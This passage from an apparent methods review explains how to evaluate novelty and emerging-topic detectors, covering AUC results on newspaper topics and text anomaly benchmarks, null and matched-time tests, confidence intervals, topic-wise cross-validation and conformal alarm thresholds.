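| Cyclical | 0–0.09 | 0–0.002 | 0.03–0.13 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Slow growth | 0.60–0.86 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.05–0.26 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Sudden event | 0.82–0.85 | 0.09–0.28 | 0.17–0.60 | 0.03–0.48 |

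TopicSketch and online LDA both found more of the documents when the topic arrived suddenly. TopicSketch had the highest recall for slow growth, but it was only 0.10 to 0.16, with precision of at most 0.23. Christophe and colleagues also varied how steeply the topic rose for these two methods, and both did better with a steeper rise. The researchers conclude that the two methods suit events better than slowly emerging topics.

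The burstiness score did very well in one of the event patterns, where it found 48% of the new documents with a precision of 0.60. But it was the worst of the five detectors on the New York Times articles.

### Results on ten newspaper topics

The table gives the AUC for each topic. The last row is the plain average, which Christophe and colleagues do not report.

| Topic | TF-IDF | Burstiness | Document frequency | Online LDA | TopicSketch |
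|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.257 | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.294 | 0.641 |
| Finances | 0.292 | 0.312 | 0.242 | 0.411 | 0.524 |
| Theatre | 0.744 | 0.412 | 0.614 | 0.531 | 0.514 |
| Art | 0.514 | 0.474 | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.531 |
| Elections | 0.334 | 0.510 | 0.378 | 0.671 | 0.751 |
| US international relations | 0.301 | 0.140 | 0.286 | 0.561 | 0.614 |
| Music | 0.588 | 0.201 | 0.514 | 0.540 | 0.485 |
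| Film | 0.675 | 0.254 | 0.612 | 0.712 | 0.631 |
| Housing | 0.300 | 0.145 | 0.241 | 0.610 | 0.524 |
| Terrorism | 0.553 | 0.341 | 0.513 | 0.491 | 0.540 |
| Mean | 0.456 | 0.307 | 0.418 | 0.534 | 0.576 |

TopicSketch has the highest mean AUC, but at 0.576 it is not much better than random ordering. It leads on four topics, TF-IDF on three, online LDA on two and document frequency on one. Without the football topic, TopicSketch's lead over online LDA in mean AUC shrinks from 0.041 to 0.007.

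Christophe and colleagues conclude that methods based on simple word counts seem to detect novelty more easily than those that compare documents in a representation space. The results only partly support this, since the burstiness score also uses word counts and did worst. The test design may also have helped TopicSketch. A withheld topic returns all at once, so its words suddenly become more frequent, which is the change TopicSketch is designed to detect.

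They attribute the weak results for terrorism to the topic staying small throughout. That could well affect methods that rely on rising word frequencies, but it is a less convincing explanation for TF-IDF, which can give a high score to a single unusual article.

### Why a very low AUC is informative

The burstiness score has an AUC below 0.5 on nine of the ten topics. For US international relations, a tagged article outranked an untagged one in only 14% of pairs, so the detector separates the two groups quite well but ranks them in the wrong order.

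As the previous section showed, random tagging mistakes can't move an AUC from one side of 0.5 to the other, so correcting for them would lower a score that is already below 0.5. If 70% of the tagged documents and 5% of the untagged ones are truly novel, as in the earlier example, an observed AUC of 0.307 corresponds to a true one of 0.20. The score of 0.14 also limits how common random mistakes could have been. The truly novel shares of the tagged and untagged documents must differ by at least 0.72, because with a smaller difference even a detector that ranked every novel document last would score above 0.14.

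Chance is also an unlikely explanation unless the topics had very few articles. That leaves a systematic cause in the detector, the topics or the choice of comparison documents.

### Why reversing the ranking is tuning

Reversing the burstiness ranking would raise its mean AUC from 0.307 to 0.693, well above TopicSketch's, and it would beat TopicSketch on eight of the ten topics. Reversing document frequency would raise its mean AUC to 0.58, slightly above TopicSketch's. Neither number would be a fair test result, because the direction of a score is a setting, and here it would be chosen after seeing the test results.

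The advantage grows with the number of choices. Reversing TF-IDF only for the five topics where it scored below 0.5 would raise its mean from 0.456 to 0.659. A detector with no skill would benefit too, because picking the better direction for each topic keeps every score at or above 0.5.

A fairer method is to choose the direction on nine topics and test it on the tenth, repeating this for each topic. For the burstiness score, reversal always does better on the nine topics, so the mean on the held-out topics is again 0.693. The effect is therefore consistent within this collection. But the idea of reversing the score came from the same ten results, and all the topics come from the same newspaper and the same three years. The reversed detector is also likely to fail elsewhere. In the simulated event where the burstiness score found nearly half of the new documents, reversing it would move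 those documents to the bottom of the list.

Gracia accounts for this kind of freedom when testing whether a detector of medical research topics beats chance. The detector picks 120 topics, and the same number of random picks from the same candidates would include 26.7 successful ones on average. Gracia shuffles the outcomes 20,000 times and each time keeps the best result from all the methods tried, allowing each method to run in either direction. The highest result was 47 successes, so a search this wide can score far above the chance average even when there is no signal. On an earlier version of the benchmark, choosing a combination of methods after seeing its score gave 88 successes, compared with 82 when the same procedure chose without seeing the score.

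### What may have reversed the scores

Christophe and colleagues do not explain the scores below 0.5, so the following explanations are inferences.

The two nearest-neighbour detectors, TF-IDF and document frequency, both score below 0.5 on football, finances, elections, international relations and housing, and above 0.5 on the other five topics, four of which concern the arts. Since both detectors fail on the same topics, the cause probably lies in the topics themselves.

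Later articles on a topic may have had earlier ones as their nearest neighbours, as happened in the simulations once about k similar documents had arrived. If the newspaper test also added each article to the reference period, most articles on a frequent topic would have had close neighbours within weeks. But this alone would only make the topic look as familiar as the rest of the newspaper, giving an AUC of about 0.5.

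An AUC well below 0.5 means that the detector usually scored the tagged articles as less novel than the untagged ones. This could happen if the tagged articles form a dense group. Football reports resemble each other, while the rest of the newspaper contains many one-off stories with no close neighbour. A detector that measures distance would rank those stories as more novel than the football reports.

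The topic may also use words that are already familiar from the reference period. After football is deleted from 1987, the remaining articles on baseball and basketball still discuss seasons, coaches and injuries. The same explanation is plausible for elections, since other political news remained. It is less satisfactory as a general explanation, because theatre also had closely related topics in the reference period, such as film, yet TF-IDF scored 0.744 on theatre.

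The burstiness score doesn't use neighbours, so it needs a different explanation. A withheld topic causes a jump in word frequencies when it returns, but most of its articles appear later, when the volume is steady again. Articles about accidents, scandals and trials would rank higher because the names in them do burst.

In that case the detector may be working correctly. A report on an unexpected scandal in 1989 is arguably more novel than that week's football results, but the test counts the football results as novel and the scandal as old. The low AUC would then reflect a mismatch between the tag and the kind of novelty the detector measures.

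An evaluator could separate some of these explanations by calculating the AUC for each month. If the AUC is low mainly because earlier articles on the topic become neighbours of later ones, it should start high in January 1988 and then drop, and keeping the reference period fixed should prevent the drop. If the topic was dense or familiar from the start, the AUC should be low from the first month.

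### What the 2019 study leaves unclear

The study does not say whether the negatives were all the untagged articles from 1988 to 1990 or only some of them. This choice could change the AUC considerably, because theatre reviews are easier to separate from business news than from film reviews.

The study reports no error bars or repeated runs for the newspaper test. It also does not state which k the nearest-neighbour methods used, or whether a document's burstiness score was the mean, the median or a percentile of its words' scores. A single very bursty name would hardly affect the median but could determine a high percentile.

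Nor is it clear how methods that raise alerts produced a ranking. If TopicSketch simply divided documents into flagged and unflagged ones, most pairs would be ties, and the AUC would equal

(1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2.

In the simulations, the detector's best recall for slow growth was 0.155. At that recall, its AUC could not exceed 0.58 even with no false alarms. A modest AUC could then mean that the detector flagged few documents, not that it ranked them badly. The score of 0.751 for elections would require a true-positive rate 50 percentage points above the false-positive rate.

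### What newer text detectors score

Most newer detectors use embeddings from pretrained language models. Xiao and Fan combined 33 embedding methods with ten detection methods and tested them on twelve datasets. The table shows five datasets and three embeddings. GloVe is an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. The Llama-3 model was fine-tuned to produce embeddings, and the last model is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Each score is an average over the ten detection methods.

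| Dataset | Share of anomalies | GloVe: AUC | GloVe: AUPRC | Llama-3: AUC | Llama-3: AUPRC | OpenAI: AUC | OpenAI: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 12% | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Text-message spam | 29% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Scientific abstracts | 31% | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Reuters news | 45% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
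| IMDB film reviews | 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The AUPRC columns are misleading without the share of anomalies in each dataset. With Llama-3, the detectors have an AUPRC of 0.63 on film reviews, where they perform close to chance, but only 0.19 on 20 Newsgroups, where they do somewhat better than chance.

Better embeddings clearly help. Over all twelve datasets, the mean AUC is 0.66 for GloVe and 0.81 for this version of Llama-3. Llama-3 still does better without the five Wikipedia datasets, whose texts the language models probably saw in training, but the means are much lower, at 0.54 and 0.72.

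Each of the three OpenAI models has an average AUPRC between 0.70 and 0.71 across the twelve datasets, compared with 0.74 for Llama-3. OpenAI's models lead on some datasets but do much worse on spam. These results don't support Xiao and Fan's statement that OpenAI's models do much better than the others on AUPRC in general.

They also report that the nearest-neighbour method had the best average, 0.907. That average uses whichever of the 33 embeddings had the highest test score on each dataset. Averaged over all the embeddings, the same method scores 0.777, slightly below an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses texts and flags those it reconstructs badly. The 0.13 difference is another example of how much choosing after seeing the test scores can raise a result.

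In a smaller experiment, Xiao and Fan showed two language models 100 normal examples, then asked them directly how anomalous each text was. On short film reviews, the language models scored 0.81 and 0.82, while the embedding methods scored no more than 0.56. Across all the datasets, however, the language models averaged only 0.55 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the embedding methods. Both were small models that newer ones have long overtaken. One scored exactly 0.5000 on three datasets, which suggests that it gave every text in them the same anomaly score.

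Cao and colleagues found even larger differences between types of anomaly. Their benchmark combines eight embedding models with eight detectors. The best AUC was 0.96 for spam emails, 0.95 for false news about COVID-19 and 0.79 for false political statements. On hate speech and offensive language, scores rarely exceeded 0.6. The best score on the smaller of these two datasets was 0.56, which is well within the range of chance because the dataset has only 21 anomalies.

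They explain that spam forms compact clusters away from normal messages, whereas hateful messages are scattered among normal ones and often depend on context. But compact clusters can cause the reversal seen in 2019. On text-message spam, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.17 with OpenAI's large embedding model and 0.23 with the small one. The data included 144 spam messages, so each could easily have had close neighbours that were also spam. ECOD, which measures how extreme a text's embedding values are compared with the whole dataset, reached 0.88 on the same messages with an older OpenAI model.

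Xiao and Fan used the same spam collection but kept all the spam out of the reference data. Their nearest-neighbour detector averaged 0.75 and reached 0.95 with the best embedding. This is fairly good evidence that spam neighbours in the reference data caused most of the reversal for Cao and colleagues, although the two studies also differ in other ways. Other causes are possible, because with GloVe the detector scored 0.35 even without those neighbours.

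### Measuring weak signals since 2024

Researchers who try to detect topics while they are still small often call them weak signals. *BERTrend* (Boutaleb, Picault and Grosjean, 2024) groups recent documents into topics and tracks each topic's popularity, which grows with new documents and decays without them. It classifies a topic as a weak signal if its popularity is rising and lies between the 10th and 50th percentiles of recent values.

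Boutaleb and colleagues tested their method on news and computer science abstracts, but only by looking at examples. In New York Times articles from January 2020, the method first classified COVID-19 as a weak signal and then, within days, as a strong one. When they told it in advance to watch for diseases and outbreaks, it picked up an article from 6 January, 12 days earlier than without this help. These cases are encouraging, but they were chosen because they are easy to interpret. The method flagged 10 to 20 weak signals every two days, and the researchers did not count how many never developed into anything important. They wrote that no established metrics existed for comparing such methods and listed developing some as future work.

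In *C-Unseen*, Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt at such a comparison, using the edit history of Wikipedia's page on OpenAI from 2015 to 2025. They split it into short factual statements and marked five major developments, such as the company's turn to defence work, along with 32 earlier facts that pointed to them. A detection counts as correct if it shares enough characteristic words with the earlier facts and comes after the first of them but no later than the development itself. The table gives the F-measure for their own method, C-Unseen, BERTrend, and BEAM, which looks for patterns in networks.

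| Shared words required | C-Unseen | BEAM | BERTrend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.27 | no correct detections | 0.07 |

Which detector scores best depends on the matching rule. BEAM leads when one shared word is enough and finds nothing when three are required. The test is also small and artificial. It covers one company, and Lairgi and colleagues added 16 facts by hand because Wikipedia had not recorded them at the time. BERTrend needs groups of similar documents, but it had only about 70 short statements per year on average.

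C-Unseen relies on a language model whose training data may already have covered later events in the OpenAI story. To test for this, Lairgi and colleagues replaced all the names with invented ones. They describe the resulting loss as limited, which is fair for the looser matching rules, but under the strictest rule the F-measure fell from 0.27 to 0.20.

They also measured lead time, the interval between the first correct detection and the development. Under the strictest rule, BERTrend was 1.7 years early on average and C-Unseen was 1.0 years early. But BERTrend's average covers only one or two of the five developments, while C-Unseen's covers about four. A method that detects only the easiest cases can have a longer average lead time than one that detects nearly all of them.

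*BackTrend* (2026) starts from mature research topics and asks language-model agents to find their early precursors. It leaves out topic-modelling systems because they produce general trends and clusters rather than the list of precursors the benchmark requires for a given topic. There is therefore still no common test on which a method like BERTrend, a document-scoring detector and a language-model agent could all be compared.

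## How to check that the score is not an artefact or chance

A detector that reaches an AUC of 0.75 on a planted topic may have responded to the new subject. It may instead have responded to differences in date, length or style between the planted documents and the rest. The score may also be due to chance, because the sample of novel documents was small.

### Running the test with nothing planted

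A null test repeats the evaluation with the same labels but without injecting the new topic. If the topic was due to arrive in July, the evaluator leaves it out, still labels documents from July onwards as "novel", and calculates the AUC. An AUC well above 0.5 means that scores rise over time for some reason other than the topic. This is likely with a fixed reference period, because the names and events in the news gradually become less like those of the reference year.

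Dates can distort the AUC even when the labels mark a topic instead of a period. The normal-speed logistic schedule described earlier releases 1,050 planted articles over 21 months, most of them late. If the rest of the stream has 2,000 articles every month, a program that ignores the text and scores each article by its month has an AUC of 0.72. For a null test of this design, the evaluator leaves out the planted articles and labels randomly chosen ordinary articles as novel, following the same schedule. The program's AUC is again 0.72, which shows that the topic did not contribute to it.

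### A benchmark with faulty flights

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran a null test on detectors that monitor a trained program as it steers a simulated lunar lander. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. Flights lasted up to 500 steps and every fault began at step 166, so about the last two-thirds of a full-length flight counted as faulty.

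For the null test, they scored normal flights but labelled everything from step 166 onwards as faulty. The table gives the resulting AUCs and the results of a fairer comparison (explained below), averaged over the nine faults.

| Detector | What its score measures | AUC on normal flights | AUC in the fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast the flight diverges from its closest match among normal flights | 0.812 | 0.539 |
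| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state from the current state and engine command | 0.675 | 0.874 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Disagreement between several predictive models | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average normal state, allowing for the usual spread | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| Time-series features | How unusual the statistics of the last few steps are | 0.642 | 0.839 |
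| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from the normal average | 0.637 | 0.495 |
| Autoencoder | Error in compressing and reconstructing the data | 0.457 | 0.705 |
| Density estimate | How rare the current state is in normal flights | 0.376 | 0.730 |

The Lyapunov detector reached 0.812 on flights with no fault because its score rises during a normal flight. On the faulty flights, its ordinary AUC was 0.901, close to the 0.935 of PEDM, the best detector in the fairer comparison. Someone who saw only these two AUCs would probably have thought both detectors were good.

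Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. The density estimate scored 0.376 on normal flights, so its scores tend to fall as a flight goes on, and an ordinary comparison of late and early steps would understate its ability.

### Subtracting the drift or matching the time

Mittag and colleagues describe two ways to deal with drift. The simpler one subtracts it:

adjusted AUC = raw AUC − null AUC + 0.5,

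with any result below 0 or above 1 set to that limit. For the Lyapunov detector, this gives 0.901 − 0.812 + 0.5 = 0.589.

The other method compares faulty and normal scores from the same part of the flight:

1. Run a flight with the fault, and keep the scores from step 166 onwards as the positives.
2. Take a flight without the fault that started from the same random seed, and keep the scores from the same steps as the negatives.
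3. Calculate the AUC from these two equally large sets, and average it over the 20 flights.

Some faults, such as sensor noise, affect only the recorded data. For these, the negatives come from the same recording before the fault was added.

Mittag and colleagues base their rankings on this matched-time AUC and use the adjusted score only as a diagnostic. They prefer matching because it removes the advantage of late steps from the comparison and uses the detectors' raw scores. If a fault does not affect the scores, the two sets have similar scores and the AUC is about 0.5, however much the scores drift.

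Another weakness of subtraction is that it caps the adjusted score. A raw AUC can't exceed 1, so a detector with a null AUC of 0.812 can't get an adjusted score above 0.688, even if it separates faulty from normal steps perfectly. For PEDM, the limit is 0.825, below the 0.874 it achieved with matching. Subtraction therefore penalises a good detector for drift that may be harmless.

Matching also showed which faults were hard to detect:

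| Fault | Best detector | Matched-time AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensor readings | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Readings jump to a new level and vary more | Density estimate | 0.997 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Engine control sticks on one command | Density estimate | 0.919 |
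| Every movement is exaggerated | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Movements are exaggerated only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |
| Exaggeration builds up over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |

The two flights can still differ in other ways after they are matched by time. A stuck engine control soon takes the lander to places it would never normally visit, and the density estimate may respond to the unusual position even if it has no information about the engine. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading that result as a diagnosis of the fault. They also tested only one simulated task and one steering program, so the ranking of the detectors may not hold elsewhere. The effect of drift on the Lyapunov detector is still convincing, because the null test shows it directly.

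### Applying the method to documents

The benchmark doesn't include text, so what follows is an application of its method, not something that Mittag and colleagues tested.

An evaluator can restrict each planted document's comparisons to other documents from the same week and source and of similar length. The matched AUC is the share of these documents that the planted one outranks, with ties counting half, averaged over all planted documents. The program that uses the month as its score would get exactly 0.5. The evaluator shouldn't match on anything that is part of being new, such as the number of unfamiliar words, because this would remove the difference the detector is supposed to find.

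With a withheld category, the evaluator can make an even closer comparison by scoring every theatre review twice, once with theatre deleted from the 1987 reference period and once with it left in. The text, date, source and length are the same both times, so any increase in the score must come from the change to the reference period. Deleting theatre also makes the reference period smaller, which can raise all distances slightly, so the evaluator should delete the same number of randomly chosen other articles from the version that keeps theatre.

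This test could help explain the very low AUCs in the previous section. Suppose football scored 0.26 when it was withheld and 0.15 when it was left in. The detector would be responding to the missing topic, but too weakly to overcome whatever makes football reports look ordinary. If both values were 0.26, the detector wouldn't be responding to the missing topic at all.

An old topic can serve as a placebo. The evaluator picks a category that is common in the reference period and releases more of its articles on the same schedule as the planted topic. A detector of new subjects should have an AUC of about 0.5 on this category, or at least one much lower than on the planted topic. If the AUC is 0.75 on both, the detector is probably responding to growth. The placebo tests whether growth without newness is enough to raise the AUC, while the control group in the 2021 study tested for a response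 to vocabulary alone.

Three more artefacts are worth checking for separately:

- Season. If the reference period runs from January to June, articles about Christmas shopping will look new in December. A reference period of at least one full year reduces the problem. The evaluator can also start the planted topic in different months and see whether the AUC changes.
- Style. If a language model wrote the planted documents, the evaluator can have it write about an old topic too and compare the results with real articles on that topic. An AUC far from 0.5 would show that the detector reacts to the writing.
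- Leftovers. To find untagged articles on a withheld topic that remain in the reference period, the evaluator can search for the topic's most typical words and read the nearest past neighbours of some planted documents.

### How far chance can move an AUC

The standard error of an AUC measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of documents to the next. A widely used formula by Hanley and McNeil (1982) needs only the AUC, A, the number of novel documents, n₁, and the number of others, n₀:

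SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀),

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) explains what these two quantities stand for. Q₁ is the chance that two random novel documents both score above one random other document. Q₂ is the chance that one random novel document scores above two random others.

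With an AUC of 0.75, 30 novel documents and 3,000 others, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. The three terms in the brackets are 0.19, 1.09 and 240.99. Their sum divided by 90,000 is 0.0027, and the square root, which is the standard error, is 0.052. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 0.65 to 0.85. This range includes the scores of both mediocre and quite good detectors.

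Adding more documents that aren't novel barely helps:

| Novel documents | Other documents | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.063 | 0.63–0.87 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.053 | 0.65–0.85 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.052 | 0.65–0.85 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 0.052 | 0.65–0.85 |
| 120 | 3,000 | 0.026 | 0.70–0.80 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 0.017 | 0.72–0.78 |

*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* (Nicholls, 2014) splits the squared standard error of the AUC into one part for each group. For an AUC of 0.75 with n₁ novel documents and n₀ others, the two parts are roughly 0.080/n₁ and 0.0375/n₀. With 30 novel documents and 3,000 others, more than 99% of the total comes from the novel documents, and adding more of the others does not reduce that part. Matching therefore loses little precision, since about ten comparison documents for each novel one are nearly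 as good as a hundred.

*The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, shows the same thing. It used the formula with an expected AUC of 0.75 and groups of 41 and 152 patients. The standard error was 0.047, slightly smaller than with the 3,030 documents above.

Two rules of thumb help with planning the sample size. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) puts the standard error of the AUC at no more than about 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the smaller group. If that group is 30 novel documents, this gives a cautious estimate of 0.091. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) suggests at least about 50 items in each group.

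The Hanley–McNeil formula assumes a typical shape for the ROC curve. Nicholls compared it with a method that uses the actual scores, using 40 sets of chemical compounds. The two agreed very well, even though many of the curves had other shapes. The largest disagreements were for two sets with only 8 and 16 positives. With very few positives, the formula can also give an upper limit above 1, which is impossible for an AUC. The strictest version of the hydrogen corpus has only 6 novel documents. With so few, an AUC of 0.75 would have an interval from about 0.5 to nearly 1 with the usual multiplier of 1.96, and the upper end would exceed 1 with the larger multiplier Nicholls recommends for small samples.

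### Comparing two detectors on the same documents

If detector A scores 0.80 and detector B scores 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.05, their intervals overlap a lot. But this doesn't settle whether A is better, because both scored the same documents. A sample that happens to contain easy documents raises both AUCs, so the difference between them varies less than the separate intervals suggest. A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

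1. Draw 30 novel documents at random from the 30 in the test. Put each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 3,000 of the other documents in the same way.
3. Calculate both detectors' AUCs on these documents and record the difference.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times, the default in *pROC*, a popular program for ROC analysis.
5. Sort the differences and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

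If this range excludes 0, the difference is unlikely to be due to which documents were in the sample. Testing both detectors on the same documents reduces the standard error of the difference more when their AUCs are more strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 0.032, compared with 0.071 if the detectors were tested on separate samples.

Detecting small differences in AUC requires many documents. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement over an AUC of 0.80, assuming equally large groups. For continuous scores, detecting an improvement of 0.10 requires 36 to 107 items per group, depending on how strongly the two tests' scores are correlated, and detecting an improvement of 0.02 requires 909 to 2,807. A test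 with 30 novel documents can therefore reliably detect only large differences.

### Why more topics help more than more documents

The calculations so far assume that the documents are independent, but articles on one topic often aren't. Thirty theatre reviews may include ten of the same new musical, which all mention the same names and plot. If one of these is easy to detect, the others probably are too, so the 30 reviews give the evaluator much less information than 30 unrelated articles would.

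*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* (Pang, Ju and colleagues, 2023) simulated this problem with repeated blood tests on pigs, using datasets of 100 animals with six samples each. When samples from the same animal were moderately or strongly correlated, an ordinary bootstrap, which draws single samples, produced 95% intervals that contained the true AUC only 55% to 82% of the time. Drawing whole animals and keeping all six samples from each raised this to about 94%. Both methods worked when the correlation was very weak.

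For news, the equivalent is to group articles about the same event and draw whole groups. An evaluator comparing two detectors this way should still use the same groups for both.

Even this interval applies only to further articles on the same topic. A claim such as "this detector finds emerging topics" covers untested topics, so the relevant sample size is the number of planted topics. Suppose a detector's true AUC varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.15, and its AUC on each topic is estimated from 30 documents with a standard error of 0.05. An estimate of its average AUC from one topic then has a standard error of 0.158. Using 300 documents on that topic reduces the standard error only to 0.151, whereas using 30 documents on each of ten topics reduces it to 0.050.

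Researchers who test medical scans have a similar rule. According to *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, once a radiologist has read 20 cases, showing the same 20 to a second radiologist is more informative than giving the first one another 20.

The 2019 newspaper results had no error bars, but the ten topics are enough for a rough estimate. If each topic counts as one observation, the 95% interval for TopicSketch's lead of 0.041 over online LDA is about −0.05 to 0.13, so the results don't show which is better on average. The ten topics also weren't a random sample, so any conclusion about other topics is weaker still.

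### Cross-validation with unseen topics

Evaluators often want to tune and test a detector on the same small collection. Cross-validation allows this by dividing the data into, say, five parts called folds and testing on each fold after training on the other four. Random folds don't work for novelty detection because they would put documents on the same new topic in both the training and test data, so the topic would no longer be new at test time.

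*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) spreads each familiar class across all folds but keeps each unfamiliar class whole in a single fold. Detectors that learn from examples of unfamiliar data can then train on some unfamiliar classes, but they are always tested on different ones.

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues also choose unfamiliar classes from every broad group and spread them over the folds, because the test is too easy if a detector learns from pictures of dogs and the unfamiliar pictures are all birds. They include examples of every subtype of a familiar class in each fold, since a detector that has never seen a particular breed may wrongly flag it as unfamiliar. In a newspaper test, this would mean planting topics from sport, politics and the arts while leaving related topics in the reference period.

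They tested the framework with eight image detection methods on eleven pairs of datasets. As a reference, they repeated random splits 100 times and noted which methods differed significantly. They then ran their cross-validation ten times. For AUC at the 5% significance level, the cross-validation found a difference in an average of 9.2 of the ten runs when the 100 splits had shown one, and in 0.9 of the ten when they hadn't.

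This is encouraging, but the two procedures reuse the same data, so their agreement doesn't show that the differences are real. Folds share most of their training data, so their results aren't independent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found that 97% of 210 studies ignored this dependence. In their simulations, the usual tests found a difference between equally good models 19% of the time with ten folds, instead of the intended 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised this to 77%. Repetition makes an average more stable, but it doesn't add new topics.

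Documents also have dates, which the image datasets in this test don't. Random folds would let the detector learn from later articles, which is how the scores reported by Zve and colleagues were raised. It is safer to divide the topics into folds but keep the documents in order of publication. The evaluator can then choose settings such as k on four folds and test on the fifth, always with a reference period earlier than the documents being scored.

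### What to report

Choices unrelated to sampling can also affect the score. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026), in *How to spot outliers*, injected eight kinds of error into a bank's daily risk figures and reported that a combination of methods had an AUC 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the best single method. They had set the size of many errors by experiment to keep them detectable, and left out two kinds in one dataset because they looked like normal values. They also used labelled errors from the test period to choose the combination's weights and thresholds. Because they describe these choices, readers can see that the test was easier than it might have been and that tuning may explain some of the advantage.

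A report on a planted-topic test should include:

- the number of topics, separate events, novel documents and other documents, and how the evaluator chose the other documents
- each detector's AUC on every topic, including topics on which it failed
- the AUC in the null test and on the placebo topic, next to the ordinary AUC
- the matched AUC, what the evaluator matched on, and how many planted documents had no match
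- the speed and strength of the injection, how the evaluator set them, and any injections left out
- the data used to choose settings, and whether any of the same topics served as the test
- a 95% interval for each AUC and each difference between detectors, stating whether the evaluator resampled documents, events or topics
- the detector's settings, random seeds and software versions

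## From a ranking to an alarm

A system that raises alarms works at a single threshold, where even a detector with a high AUC can perform badly.

Suppose the scores of novel documents and of ordinary ones each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and the AUC is 0.95. The two averages are then √2 × 1.645 = 2.33 standard deviations apart, where 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 95% of the time. A threshold that only 1% of ordinary documents exceed is also 2.33 standard deviations above their average. This is the average score of the novel documents, so the detector finds half of them. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold has to be 3.09 standard deviations above the ordinary documents' average, and the detector finds only 22% of the novel ones.

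In a stream with 100,000 documents a day, 100 of them novel, the daily results would be:

| False-positive rate | Novel documents found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 4,995 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 100 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 10 | 45% |

At the 1% setting, fewer than one alarm in twenty is correct. A precision of 90% would require a threshold so high that the detector found fewer than one of the 100 novel documents on an average day. False alarms also accumulate over time, even at a low rate. A rate of 0.1% on readings that arrive every ten seconds produces a false alarm about every three hours (*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, 2026).

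Finding 22% of the novel documents may be enough to catch an emerging topic, since the company needs to notice the topic, not every complaint about it. If the detector had an independent 22% chance of flagging each novel document, it would have an 87% chance of flagging at least one of the first eight. But documents on the same topic often have similar scores, so the real chance could be much lower. A reader also has to recognise the flagged document among 100 false alarms.

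Other detectors with the same AUC do better or worse at these settings, depending on how widely the scores of novel documents vary:

| Spread of novel scores, compared with ordinary ones | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 16% | 0.6% |
| Equal | 50% | 22% |
| Double | 75% | 62% |

### Setting a threshold from past documents

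Nobody has examples of next year's topics, so evaluators usually set the threshold from past documents alone. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives an exact rule, which works as follows for documents:

1. Divide the past documents into two parts and fit the detector on one of them. For the nearest-neighbour detector, this part contains the documents that it compares new ones with.
2. Score the other part, the calibration documents. If they were also in the comparison set, each would be its own nearest neighbour and score 0.
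3. Choose a false-positive rate α, sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Flag every new document that scores above it.

With 1,000 calibration documents and α = 0.01, k is 991, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If a new ordinary document is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 scores, it has a 10 in 1,001 chance of scoring above the threshold. With 500 calibration documents and α = 0.001, k would be 501, but there are only 500 scores, so the detector can't flag anything at that level.

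*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes an equivalent method. To get a p-value, count the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new document's score, add 1 and divide by n + 1. The detector flags the document if the p-value is α or less.

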